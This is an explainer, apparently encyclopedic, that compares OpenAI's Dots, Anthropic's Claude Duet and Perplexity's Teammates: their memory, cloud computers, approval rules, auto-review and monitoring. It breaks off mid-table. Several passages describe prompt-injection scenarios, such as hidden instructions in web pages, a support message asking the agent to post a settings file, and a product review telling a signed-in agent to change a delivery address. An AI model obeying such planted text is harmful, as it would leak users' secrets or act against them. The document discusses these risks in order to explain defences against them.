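# Perplexity Teammates, OpenAI Dots and Anthropic Claude Duet: three always-on work agents compared

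## What an always-on work agent is, and the products that came before (January 2025 to September 2026)

An always-on work agent is an AI system that keeps pursuing its user's goals between conversations. It can start working at a scheduled time, when a message arrives or when one of its own periodic checks prompts it, without a new request from the user. Three companies released such agents for office work in autumn 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched Dots on September 29. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Duet on October 21, and Perplexity, which began with an AI search engine, released Teammates on November 4.

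Most public information about the three agents comes from the companies that sell them, so it matters who else, if anyone, has checked a claim. Most of the agents' parts existed before the agents did. Between January 2025 and September 2026, the same companies and Meta released products that each supplied a part: a browser that an AI model could operate, a computer in the cloud, notes that remain after a conversation ends, or a way to start work on a schedule.

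### Chatbots, agents and always-on agents

A chatbot can draft a reply to an awkward email from a coworker, but the user then has to copy, check and send it. An agent can also act. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains the difference with the same example, in which an agent could in theory receive the coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply on its own.

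An ordinary agent acts on request. The user writes "answer Maria about Thursday", and the agent does so and stops. The user gives an always-on agent a standing goal, such as keeping supplier deliveries on schedule, and the agent handles each new email or missed date as it comes up, for weeks if necessary. It may also do proactive work, meaning work nobody specifically requested, such as drafting a reminder to a supplier who has stopped replying.

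The model underneath can be the same in all three cases. In IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough*, Gabe Goodhart, chief architect of AI open innovation, credits the surge of interest in agents to two very old programming devices. The loop makes a program repeat a task, and the cron job runs a command at a set time. This account seems right, and it explains why the boundary is blurry. An agent that sends the same sales report every Monday has little more than a timer. An always-on agent in the full sense also keeps its goal and accumulated notes from one run to the next.

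### One night through the cycle

Suppose a customer of a small software company posts in a Slack channel at two in the morning that the export button now produces an empty file. The engineers are asleep and their laptops are closed, but the company has an always-on agent with a standing goal to look into bug reports and have a fix ready for review.

Software watches the channel and starts the agent when something new appears there, in this case the customer's message. The agent could instead run on a schedule and check the channel every hour, but that would use some AI even on quiet nights, and a report might go unread for 59 minutes.

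Next, the agent retrieves its stored memory. The model starts the run without any information from last week, so the software around it finds notes relevant to the message and adds them to the model's input. Tonight, these notes might record that an engineer changed the export code on Thursday and that the team wants a new test with every fix.

Using the notes and the complaint, the agent plans to reproduce the fault, find the change that caused it, write a fix, run the tests and draft a reply to the customer. It may start other agents, called sub-agents, to each handle one part of the task. One could search old conversations for similar complaints while another reads Thursday's code.

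The agent then acts through a plugin or a browser. A plugin, which some companies call a connector, lets an agent read from or act in another service. The agent can use one to fetch the code from GitHub, where many companies keep theirs. If no plugin exists, the agent can open a browser and click through a site as a person would. Here it could open the product's web page, press the export button and see whether the file is empty.

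Before any action that matters, the agent checks its approval rules, the settings that require it to ask before some kinds of action and forbid others. In this example, the engineers let the agent read code and run tests freely, but it must ask before it writes to a customer, and it may never change the live product. So it files its correction as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague must review, and holds its reply to the customer as a draft. The agent checks these rules many times a night.

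At eight the agent posts a report with the cause, the proposed fix and a draft reply awaiting approval. It also saves what it learned. If an engineer rejects the fix because it slows down large exports, the agent should save that objection too, so that its next attempt accounts for it. Staff at Anthropic already work this way with their own agents. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), an engineering leader has the agents compile a weekly report with a section on "lessons & missteps", so that they don't repeat mistakes.

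Parts of this night resemble what OpenAI describes as routine. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can turn a written bug ticket into a tested pull request in a single flow. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that when someone at OpenAI posts a bug in the company's Slack, its agents start investigating right away. Both accounts rely on OpenAI's own claims, and neither gives a figure for how often the fixes are good.

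How useful the agent is overnight depends on what it can do without approval. If the engineers had required it to ask before running the tests, it would have stopped at ten past two and waited six hours for an answer. If they had let it write to customers, it could have sent the customer a wrong diagnosis before anyone woke up.

### Why the agent needs stored memory

Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, but problems begin before the window is full. Eugene Vinitsky, an assistant professor at New York University, told IBM that an agent's performance degrades as its input grows, and that it can start to forget things or fail at its task.

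An always-on agent runs into this limit sooner than a chatbot does. Models read text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. If a model has a window of one million tokens and a team produces 150,000 tokens of messages, documents and code changes a day (both figures are only for illustration), the window would fill up during the seventh day. An agent working on a three-month goal therefore can't fit everything in its window, even if the next model has a larger one.

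The usual solution is persistent memory, which is information that the provider stores outside the model and brings back in later sessions, such as preferences, project files and past decisions. Only the notes relevant to the current task need to enter the context window. But the agent can't recall a fact it never saved, and an outdated note can make it confidently wrong. Agents also get no context from hallway conversations or private messages, so Anthropic advises teams to make decisions in writing and in shared channels.

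Sub-agents also ease this limit. Each starts with a mostly empty context window, does its own piece of work, and can return a short result instead of everything it read.

### Why work with the laptop closed needs a cloud computer

An agent needs a computer to run tests, browsers and file conversions. If it uses the user's laptop, closing the lid stops the work. A cloud computer is a virtual machine on the provider's servers, where the agent can run programs and a browser while the user's devices are off.

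An agent that can be reached from a phone is not necessarily always on, though product announcements make the two easy to confuse. In March 2026 Anthropic released Dispatch, a feature for its desktop agent Claude Cowork. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) says users can launch a task from a phone while the work runs on their local machine. That computer therefore has to be awake for the task to run.

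The cloud has its own drawback, because an agent there can't access files on the user's laptop unless the user uploads them or connects the service that holds them. But it improves security by avoiding the first of three dangers that Goodhart describes in the IBM piece, an agent with unrestricted access to a person's own computer. The second is destructive permission: an agent allowed to delete email can wrongly decide to do so, wherever it runs. The third is prompt injection.

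### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Goodhart's interviewer compares it to handing a new employee a folder of research documents with a note hidden in one of them telling her to wire money to a stranger.

In the bug example, the customer's message might have had a second paragraph asking for the contents of the settings file to be posted in the channel, so that the fault could be reproduced. An engineer would notice that an outsider was asking for what may well be passwords. The model receives the company's instructions and the customer's words as text in the same window, and it has to work out from that text which of them carries authority, which it sometimes gets wrong. The instruction can also be hidden from people. OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that a web page could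 contain it in invisible elements or metadata, and that the agent might then pass private data to the attacker or take a harmful action on a site where the user had logged in.

Always-on work makes this worse because the agent reads far more text that its user never chose, such as every message in a public support channel, and often does so while nobody is watching. An instruction that gets into the notes it keeps as memory could also return in later sessions. Tests of how often such attacks succeed against the autumn products came after launch.

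### OpenAI: from a supervised browser to scheduled work

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It could scroll, click and type on websites, but it could not do much analysis or write a detailed report. A separate OpenAI tool, deep research, could do both, but it could not log in to a site or operate one.

ChatGPT agent, launched on July 17, 2025, combined the two. It worked on its own virtual computer, which had a visual browser for pages designed for people, a text browser for faster reading, and a terminal for running code. It could also read from connected services such as Gmail, but the user still had to take over the browser and log in before it could act on those sites. Users could schedule a completed task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday morning, so the product already had a first part of the always-on cycle.

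OpenAI designed the safeguards for an agent with a person at the screen. It trained the agent to ask permission before a purchase, to require active oversight while it sent an email, and to refuse bank transfers. An agent that works overnight can still ask permission and refuse tasks, but it can't rely on live oversight. Much of the later work on approval rules and automatic checks is an attempt to replace that oversight.

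Another obstacle was how long an agent could keep working. Atlas, the web browser that OpenAI released later in 2025, had an agent mode too, but automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes in an earlier test by Ars Technica, according to the site's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

In April 2026 OpenAI moved from single users to teams with workspace agents, first offered as a research preview (an early release to a limited group, with features and terms that could still change). A team describes a workflow in plain language, and ChatGPT helps define the steps and connect the tools. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reports that these agents run in the cloud, keep a memory that the team can correct, and start on a schedule or when someone makes a request in Slack. One of OpenAI's sample agents watches support channels and public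 forums and turns complaints into ranked tickets, which is close to the first half of the bug example.

ChatGPT Work followed on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that can stay with a project for hours, which would address the complaint about endurance. Its Scheduled Tasks can run once, repeat at set times or when an event occurs, or monitor something for changes. OpenAI built ChatGPT Work on Codex, which by then had more than 5 million weekly users, over a million of whom used it for work outside software development.

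ChatGPT Work also introduced auto-review, in which a second model checks important actions before the agent takes them. An approval rule stops the agent until a person answers, whereas auto-review can let it keep working when nobody is available to supervise. The user must then rely on the second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

Where ChatGPT Work runs depends on how the user opens it. On the web, it can use uploaded files, online information and connected tools. In the desktop app, it may also work with approved files and applications on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education*. A scheduled task that uses those files or applications presumably still needs the computer to be on.

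### Perplexity Computer, the system under Teammates

Perplexity's first agent was the AI assistant in Comet, a web browser the company released in 2025. Techzine treats Comet and its assistant as the foundation for Computer, which Perplexity launched on February 25, 2026. Perplexity later built Teammates on Computer.

A user of Computer describes a result and leaves the steps to the system. In Perplexity's *What is Computer?*, the sample request is to research a company's top five competitors, compare their prices, make a slide deck of the findings and email it to the team. Computer breaks the goal into tasks and works out their order. The five searches don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. Once all five are finished, Computer builds the comparison table, uses it to make the slides, and then emails the deck through the user's connected Gmail account.

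Sub-agents carry out the tasks. Perplexity describes specialists for market research, financial analysis and news monitoring, and others that only coordinate the handoffs between them. They work asynchronously, so one can draft a document while another is still collecting the data for it. The coordinating system tracks progress until it has met the objective and, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Challenges OpenClaw With Managed AI Agent*, combines the outputs into one deliverable. If it runs into a problem, it can start more sub-agents to solve it, according to Techzine.

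Vinitsky's rule is that N agents can finish a task N times as fast as one if somebody coordinates them correctly and the task splits into simultaneous streams. Few office tasks split completely. Suppose that researching each of five competitors takes 12 minutes, and that the table, slides and email take another 20 minutes in total. A single agent needs 5 × 12 + 20 = 80 minutes. Five sub-agents finish the research in 12 minutes, but the rest still takes 20, so they need 32 minutes and are 2.5 times as fast as one agent, not five times.

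Computer also chooses a model for each job. Goldman (2026) reports in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* that it drew on 19 models at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 directed the work and wrote code. Google's Gemini did deep research, and two other Google models, Nano Banana and Veo 3.1, made images and video. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, handled light tasks where speed mattered, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 handled broad searches and recall from long texts. This lineup dates from February 2026, and the main suppliers have released newer models since.

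Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, told Goldman, "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." The obvious weakness is that Perplexity rents its most important models from competitors. Srinivas told her in February that he wasn't worried about OpenAI or Anthropic limiting access, and that Perplexity would adapt if they did. Neither company yet sold an always-on agent that would compete with Teammates. Jones (2026), in *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent*, also warned that a service that switches between models loses its point if they become interchangeable commodities.

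Perplexity already described Computer as an always-on agent. It keeps preferences and context across sessions, runs scheduled jobs, and can watch email, calendars, files or flight status and act when a condition is met. It can also send a morning briefing or a deadline reminder without a prompt. But each task uses credits, the units Perplexity uses to measure a subscriber's usage allowance. When the credits run out, active tasks pause until the subscriber gets more.

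Perplexity makes the more ambitious claim that Computer can run on its own for hours or even months, and press coverage of the launch repeats this without testing it. Engineers at IBM were skeptical of the marketing. Aaron Baughman, an IBM Distinguished Engineer, said Perplexity's phrase "fully autonomous project management" overpromised, though he agreed that the design builds on years of academic work on coordinating agents.

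Nearly all sources indicate that Computer runs entirely in the cloud. On launch day, Srinivas contrasted it with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people install on their own machines. He told Goldman that Perplexity's system runs remotely in a locked-down environment and doesn't have full control over any personal device. Perplexity's help page likewise describes an isolated cloud sandbox with no complicated local installation. TechSpot adds that each process gets its own isolated cloud environment with a file system and a web browser. Gizmodo gave a different account in an article about a later product, writing that Computer took the same approach as OpenClaw, with the agent on a dedicated device such as a Mac mini and only the AI processing in the cloud.

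The names probably caused the mix-up. In March 2026 Perplexity announced a separate product called Personal Computer, which TechRadar's *'AI is the Computer'* quotes the company as saying runs on a dedicated Mac mini connected to Perplexity's servers. Gizmodo's description matches that product exactly. OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw* distinguishes Personal Computer, which runs on a local device, from Perplexity Computer, which runs in the cloud. Perplexity Computer is the one that matters for Teammates. A third variant, Portable Computer, arrived in August 2026 and runs even the AI model on the user's hardware. According to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC*, it prompts the user for permission before sending a difficult step to a cloud model.

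### Anthropic's Cowork and Claude Tag

Anthropic entered always-on work with two products. Claude Cowork is for one person's private tasks and, as with Dispatch, did them on that person's own machine. Claude Tag, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, puts agents into a team's Slack channels, where many people can give them work.

A shared agent in Claude Tag has its own memory and credentials. It signs in to other services with its own account instead of an employee's, so its access can be set separately from any one colleague's. Teams also give agents defined roles. One agent might be responsible for a project's data analysis while another enforces the design standard.

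Anthropic also says its own staff write down a broad goal and name the particular agents they trust to suggest new projects towards it. They give an agent more freedom one type of task at a time, after repeated successes, and some engineers now send agents to handle 500 bug fixes independently. That figure comes from an article promoting the product, and there is no count of how many fixes held up. The method is more persuasive than the figure, because staff began by reviewing every decision by hand and often set a second agent to check the first one's work.

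For anything sensitive, Anthropic directed users to a direct message with Claude, the ordinary Claude app or Cowork. It still had no assistant that was both private and always on.

### Meta's Muse

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was first with a product for the general public. It launched Muse for adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send an email or book a trip, and it can also work independently on a long-term goal, such as a year's exercise plan.

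Muse had most of the features that the autumn work agents would advertise. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It stores details that a person mentioned only once and uses them to make unprompted suggestions. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Users can adjust how proactive it is. It can pay with a one-time card number, so the shop never sees the user's real one. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists a free tier, which Meta expects most people to stay on, and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

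Ortutay ended her report on the launch by asking whether people would use it. Three weeks later OpenAI released Dots, and Riley compared it with Meta's Muse the same day, noting that both gave the agent a dedicated computer in the cloud. Muse was free for most uses, while Dots went first to subscribers on OpenAI's Pro and Business Premium plans.

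## OpenAI Dots: a personal agent with its own cloud computer (September 29, 2026)

OpenAI introduced Dots on September 29, 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. A dot is a personal agent inside ChatGPT. The owner gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes each dot as a colorful, fuzzy character that the owner can name.

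OpenAI first pitched the agents mostly for work. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, the company says a dot can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. OpenAI's December 2 post, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, adds household jobs. As examples, OpenAI says a dot might catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or watch several websites for apartments within a budget.

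At launch, owners had to create their dot on a computer, in the ChatGPT desktop app or on the web. By December, they could do it from a tab in the phone app. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes setting one up this way and then getting notifications about things it had flagged, without typing further instructions.

### The model behind a dot

Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* notes that the launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

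It's unclear whether dots still run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list new models for other parts of ChatGPT in the following month, such as GPT-6.1 Terra for ChatGPT Work and Codex on October 26, but no change for dots up to October 30. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, would be the obvious replacement. In December, Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, told Ortiz that progress on the capability and efficiency of OpenAI's models had let the company offer dots to more subscribers. That fits a switch to the newer model, but OpenAI could also have found a cheaper way to run the original one.

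A review from October may describe a different model from the one a new owner gets in December, even though the product has the same name.

### The computer, the browser and the apps

Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and the owner can open that computer at any time to see what the dot is doing. If a dot has spent ten minutes on the wrong page of a supplier's website, the owner can see that without having to work it out from a progress report. But most owners won't watch for long, since the product is meant to free them to do other things.

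A dot can reach its owner's information through plugins, which according to Riley connect it to more than 4,000 apps. For sites without a plugin, it can use the browser. It can also work directly on the owner's laptop if the owner permits it.

Take the internet bill. If the provider emails its bills, a dot could read them through an email plugin and compare this month's amount with last month's. It could then use its browser to look up what other providers charge at the same address. If the owner keeps the contract as a file on a laptop, the dot would need access to that machine to find out whether there is a cancellation fee, unless the owner uploads the file. (OpenAI gives only the outline of this example, so the steps are a guess at how a dot would do it.)

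The figure of 4,000 apps doesn't measure how much a dot can do in each one. What a dot can do through a plugin depends on the permissions of the connected account, the app's own limits and, at work, the employer's settings. For example, a dot may be able to read every invoice in an accounting program but not create one.

Owners can use the cloud browser settings in ChatGPT to control which websites a dot may open. Some websites probably block dots as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index includes a guide for site operators who want to allow ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which suggests that some sites block that browser by default.

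Laptop access is the most useful of the three for people with years of local files, but it removes part of the protection of a separate computer. People who can put the relevant files in a connected cloud folder have little reason to grant it.

### What a dot remembers

OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of its launch post, says that a dot learns continuously from feedback. Over time it should pick up its owner's preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work. For example, if an owner keeps shortening the dot's drafts to clients, later drafts should be shorter.

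This kind of learning is most likely persistent memory, with the underlying model unchanged. OpenAI describes a dot's "memory" as shared across several channels, which fits notes stored outside the model. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI also uses a dot's work to train future models, so a dot should keep its memory even if its owner turns training off.

A dot also keeps its memory across channels. Riley reports that an owner can start a project in ChatGPT and pass it to a team in Slack without briefing the agent again. Otherwise, the owner would spend a few minutes explaining the project at every change of app, and would probably leave something out.

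It also creates a privacy problem that a chatbot in a single window doesn't have. Suppose a dot has learned from its owner's email that a client is close to leaving. The owner then asks it in a shared Slack channel to summarize the client's project for six colleagues. The dot has to decide whether to include the client's doubts, and if it wrongly includes them, all six colleagues will see them.

OpenAI warns about a similar risk with @ChatGPT, a separate shared assistant that is easy to confuse with dots because organizations can install it in the same apps, Slack and Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* tells users to consider who can see a reply before they put information in a message or authorize a request that uses a personal connection. At launch, @ChatGPT did not record or access memory, so people had to include any context it needed in the request.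 This made it more tedious to use than a dot, but also limited the private information it could reveal.

Owners can inspect some of what a dot has stored, though it's harder to establish how much they can delete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* covers the general memory feature, which can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can review, change or remove what it holds. It is not clear whether a dot uses that memory or has its own. If it has its own, deleting a fact from ChatGPT's memory might not delete it from the dot's. OpenAI also has a help article on dots and privacy, which is worth reading before connecting a work inbox.

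In the release notes, OpenAI also leaves out most of how memory works, including any size limit or retention period, how a dot chooses which memories to retrieve for a task, and what it does when two memories conflict. Handling conflicts is probably the most important of these in daily use. If an owner says in October that a client pays within 30 days, and in November that the client now pays within 60, the dot needs to use the second figure.

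### From a forgotten invoice to a sent one

In OpenAI's best example of proactive work, an early tester from outside the company had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Riley included the story in a report on the launch, but it came from OpenAI, and one success is little evidence of how many useless or mistaken suggestions the tester also received. The example is still useful for tracing the controls on a dot's actions, because the dot began the work unasked and the result was an invoice to another company.

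When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this research, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) adds that dots can run scheduled checks between conversations. In the tester's case, a dot could have found the email accepting his article and noticed that there was no matching invoice, without needing write access.

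The restriction prevents the worst kind of surprise, in which an agent acts on its own idea without being asked. But it doesn't limit what the dot reads, so a prompt injection in an email can still reach the model during a read-only session. The restriction also applies only when a dot has no task. Once the owner assigns one, only the other controls limit what the dot can do.

**Custom Rules.** OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, a feature that lets owners set preferences for what a dot does on its own. These are like the approval rules in the bug example, but one person writes them for one agent. A freelancer might let a dot file receipts and put deadlines in a calendar, but require it to ask before emailing an editor.

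How well the rules work depends on whether the owner foresees the right cases. Someone who writes "ask before sending email" may not think of website contact forms, which also send messages to strangers. The next control is meant to catch some of what the rules miss.

**Auto-review.** Any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must pass auto-review before a dot takes it. ChatGPT Work already had a check by a second model, also called auto-review. Sending the invoice would clearly need this review, since it shares the tester's details and makes a claim in his name.

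Auto-review can plausibly catch an invoice addressed to the wrong company, or one that a hidden instruction has altered to include a stranger's bank account. It is less likely to catch a wrong fee. If the only email on file mentions $400 and the editor later agreed to $450 by phone, neither model has the information to detect the error. The tester knows the agreed fee, which is a good reason to require his approval even after a second model has passed the invoice.

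It's unclear which decisions OpenAI leaves to auto-review and which go to the owner, and much of a dot's risk depends on that division. Keverenge's launch report mentions approval before sensitive actions, and the tester had to approve his invoice. But approving every calendar entry would be exhausting, so some actions presumably need only the second model's approval.

On December 2 OpenAI added **Activity View**, a screen where owners can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background tasks. According to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese account of the update, the screen lists what the dot is watching and working on, and owners can also check results and delete tasks there.

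Owners could already watch a dot work on its cloud computer, but a live screen doesn't easily show what the dot did earlier or everything it is monitoring. A list also helps owners notice standing tasks they have forgotten. For example, someone who found an apartment in October may still have a dot checking listings in December. Deleting a task does not necessarily delete what the dot learned while doing it.

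**Monitoring by OpenAI.** A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. Unlike Auto-review, which deals with particular actions before a dot takes them, this system can interrupt the whole agent. That could help when a series of steps is harmful but each step looks harmless. Riley doesn't report what triggers a pause, how often OpenAI expects one or how quickly the owner finds out. An unexplained stop at midnight could be a serious problem for an owner with a deadline.

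OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes." The clearest fixed limits are that a dot needs its owner's approval to use saved passwords or make purchases, though it still carries out the steps itself.

A dot may also refuse some tasks even if its owner's rules allow them. For instance, the 2025 ChatGPT agent refused to make bank transfers, and it is uncertain whether dots do too. The help article on dots and privacy covers when a dot needs approval and is the place to check before connecting anything that can move money.

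OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes safeguards, permissions and approvals under the heading "You're always in control", which slightly overstates the owner's control. The owner controls the rules, the approvals and the off switch, but auto-review and the monitoring system belong to OpenAI, and the owner depends on them while asleep.

### Passwords and purchases

Since December 2, a dot has been able to sign in to websites by itself, which the 2025 ChatGPT agent could not do. The dot needs its owner's approval and uses logins saved in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password.

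According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in to a particular website, and the owner checks the address and approves a saved login. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies, the small files that keep a visitor logged in. OpenAI says the AI model never sees the password when the owner uses 1Password.

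Hiding the password is an improvement because the model can't reveal a password to an attacker if it has never read it. But an attacker often doesn't need the password if the dot is already signed in. Suppose the owner approves a login to an online shop on Monday so that the dot can check a delivery. On Wednesday the dot returns to the shop, still signed in, and reads a product review with a hidden instruction to change the delivery address. The owner's approval on Monday covered only the login, so it doesn't prevent the change. The dot has to ignore the instruction, or one of the later checks has to stop the change.

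OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce this risk but don't remove it. Xcelcor advises owners to check several settings before they approve a login, including which sites the dot may open, which password manager they have connected, what the dot remembers, and whether its work trains OpenAI's models. Checking the permitted sites probably helps most, because a dot limited to four familiar websites will encounter far fewer hostile pages than one that can open any site. Clearing the cookies after a one-off job would also help, though the owner would have to approve the login again next time.

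In the United States, dots can buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, which stores the owner's payment card. The owner must approve each purchase separately, whereas an approved login can cover days of activity on a site.

OpenAI's refund example falls between the two. A dot finds that a TV its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The worst likely outcome is a rejected request, so jobs like this seem sensible to try first.

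### Where people can reach a dot

Owners can talk to the same dot in several places, and OpenAI added to them during the autumn.

| Channel | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT on desktop, web and mobile, by message or call | Available since launch |
| Slack and Microsoft Teams | Announced at launch |
| Text messages through iMessage or RCS | In beta since October 28, for eligible Pro users |
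| Apple CarPlay, by voice | Included in the December 2 account |
| The dot's own email address | Announced, still to come |
| Live meetings | In development |

The Japanese launch post lists text messages among the channels, but according to OpenAI's release notes, texting did not start until October 28, and only as a beta in the United States. Texting works through iMessage on iPhones and RCS, a newer standard for text messages, on Android phones. The dot can text first when it has an update, and it uses the same memory and plugins as in the ChatGPT app.

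A dot can exchange texts only with its owner. Neither the dot nor OpenAI gets access to the owner's other text conversations. Messages to and from the dot pass through Linq, an outside messaging company. OpenAI says it tested the arrangement extensively for security weaknesses, using its own models and third-party security firms, but its release note includes no findings.

Email will be harder to close off. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the plan as a way to copy an assistant in on a message, and an owner will also be able to forward a thread that needs attention. Such threads usually contain text from other people, which could include a prompt injection. If strangers can also email the address directly, they could put text in front of the agent without going through the owner. OpenAI could accept mail only from the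 owner, as it does with texts, but it would still have to handle whatever the owner forwards.

OpenAI is working on dots that can join meetings, take notes, answer the owner's questions privately and start on the follow-up work. This would give a dot some of the spoken context that agents otherwise miss, but it would also put one person's agent in a conversation with people who may not have agreed to have it there.

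### Specialist dots for employers

At DevDay, OpenAI also previewed specialist dots, a different product from personal dots. A personal dot belongs to one person and works through the apps and logins they have connected. An employer sets up a specialist dot for a single defined job and gives it its own identity and credentials. OpenAI tested specialist dots internally on jobs including procurement and invoice processing.

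The tester's personal dot prepared the invoice from his records, to go out in his name. At the publication, a specialist dot might receive the invoice, match it to the commission and queue it for payment. If that dot used an employee's login, its actions would appear in the company's records as the employee's, and it would stop working when the employee left. If it has its own account, the company can see which entries it made, and can let it read commissions and queue payments without giving it access to the employee's email.

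Separate credentials limit how far an agent's mistake can spread and make the mistake easier to trace, but they don't improve the agent's judgment. Anthropic had already chosen the same arrangement for Claude Tag.

Employers start with a focused pilot, in which OpenAI engineers help define the agent's responsibilities. That suggests these are hard to define. A company would have to decide, for instance, whether an agent that processes invoices may also question them. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that companies can manage specialist dots in Agent 365, using Agent 365's governance and security controls.

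Individual owners may also end up with several assistants rather than one. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on launch day that users would soon be able to control several dots.

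## Anthropic Claude Duet: an assistant that briefs its user and asks before acting (October 21, 2026)

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21, 2026, three weeks after OpenAI launched Dots. Duet is a separate app in which Claude works as a personal assistant. It reads the user's email, calendar and other connected accounts, sends a summary each morning, and writes again during the day if it finds something that needs attention. The user can also give it tasks.

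CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) names Muse and Dots as Duet's competitors, but Anthropic aims at a narrower group. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) that it built the app for professionals and small business owners "with more on their plates than they can track." Users had to join a waitlist at launch, so few people outside Anthropic could check its description of the product.

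Before Duet, Anthropic already had an agent that could work while the user's laptop was closed. Claude Cowork first ran on the user's own machine, but according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it started running remotely on July 7, with scheduled tasks that need no device online. Cowork users still had to decide in advance what to schedule, whereas Duet looks through the user's accounts for things to do and starts the conversation itself.

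### What the morning brief contains

Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the app's product page, includes a sample conversation with someone who runs a chain of cafés and is raising money from investors. The morning brief has five items:

- A job candidate's other offer expires at 6 p.m. All three finalists are down for today, and the invitations are ready.
- A customer wants changes to a $410,000 renewal, including 60 days to pay.
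- A new café in Chicago needs a health permit.
- Investors meet on Thursday, and two slides in the presentation need the owner's eye.
- Customers got 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, and Duet has drafted the refunds.

This is more useful than a list of unread messages because Duet has already done some work on each item. It has summarized the customer's changes and filled in the county's permit form. It has also found that 19 of the 27 wrong orders came from the same place, which someone answering the complaints one by one could easily miss.

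The owner can then see more detail. For the Chicago opening, Duet has built a 41-item checklist based on the chain's last two openings. It counts 33 items as done or on track, is watching seven, and needs the owner for one, the permit.

Anthropic wrote the sample, so it shows Duet making no mistakes. In real use, Duet might count a late delivery among the 33 items on track. The owner probably wouldn't notice, since the brief is meant to save them from reading all 41.

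Users can assign Duet tasks ranging from scheduling a meeting to building dashboards, sales forecasts and web apps. Duet can also connect to QuickBooks and Stripe, so it should be able to prepare invoices. Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that Duet returns finished work as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck for the user to review.

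Anthropic staff supplied the first examples of real use. Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses the assistant to schedule user interviews and ship code. Boris Cherny, who works on the coding agent Claude Code, talks through his to-dos with it on walks.

Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches its more powerful Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than the previous Opus. The lower cost suits an agent that keeps checking an inbox. The release notes list no changes to Duet between its launch and November 12.

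### How long an urgent email can wait

Duet checks connected apps every few hours, according to both EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) and BriefTea's *Anthropic's new Claude Duet app messages you before you ask*. Anthropic says that Duet "keeps tabs on" these apps throughout the day, which could be misread as continuous monitoring.

If "every few hours" means every four, Duet might run its checks at 8 a.m., noon and 4 p.m. Suppose the job candidate from the sample brief emails at 12:05 p.m. to say that the other company now wants her answer by 3 p.m. instead of 6. Duet wouldn't read her email until 4 p.m., an hour after her deadline, so it would be too late even if it judged the email's urgency perfectly.

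If the email had arrived at 11:55, Duet would have found it five minutes later, so whether Duet helps depends partly on when an email arrives. If checks are T hours apart and an email needs attention within d hours, the chance that the next check comes too late is (T − d) / T when d is less than T, and zero otherwise. This assumes that emails arrive at random times and that Duet checks day and night.

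| Time between checks | Checks per day | Average wait | Chance of missing a 1-hour deadline | Chance of missing a 3-hour deadline |
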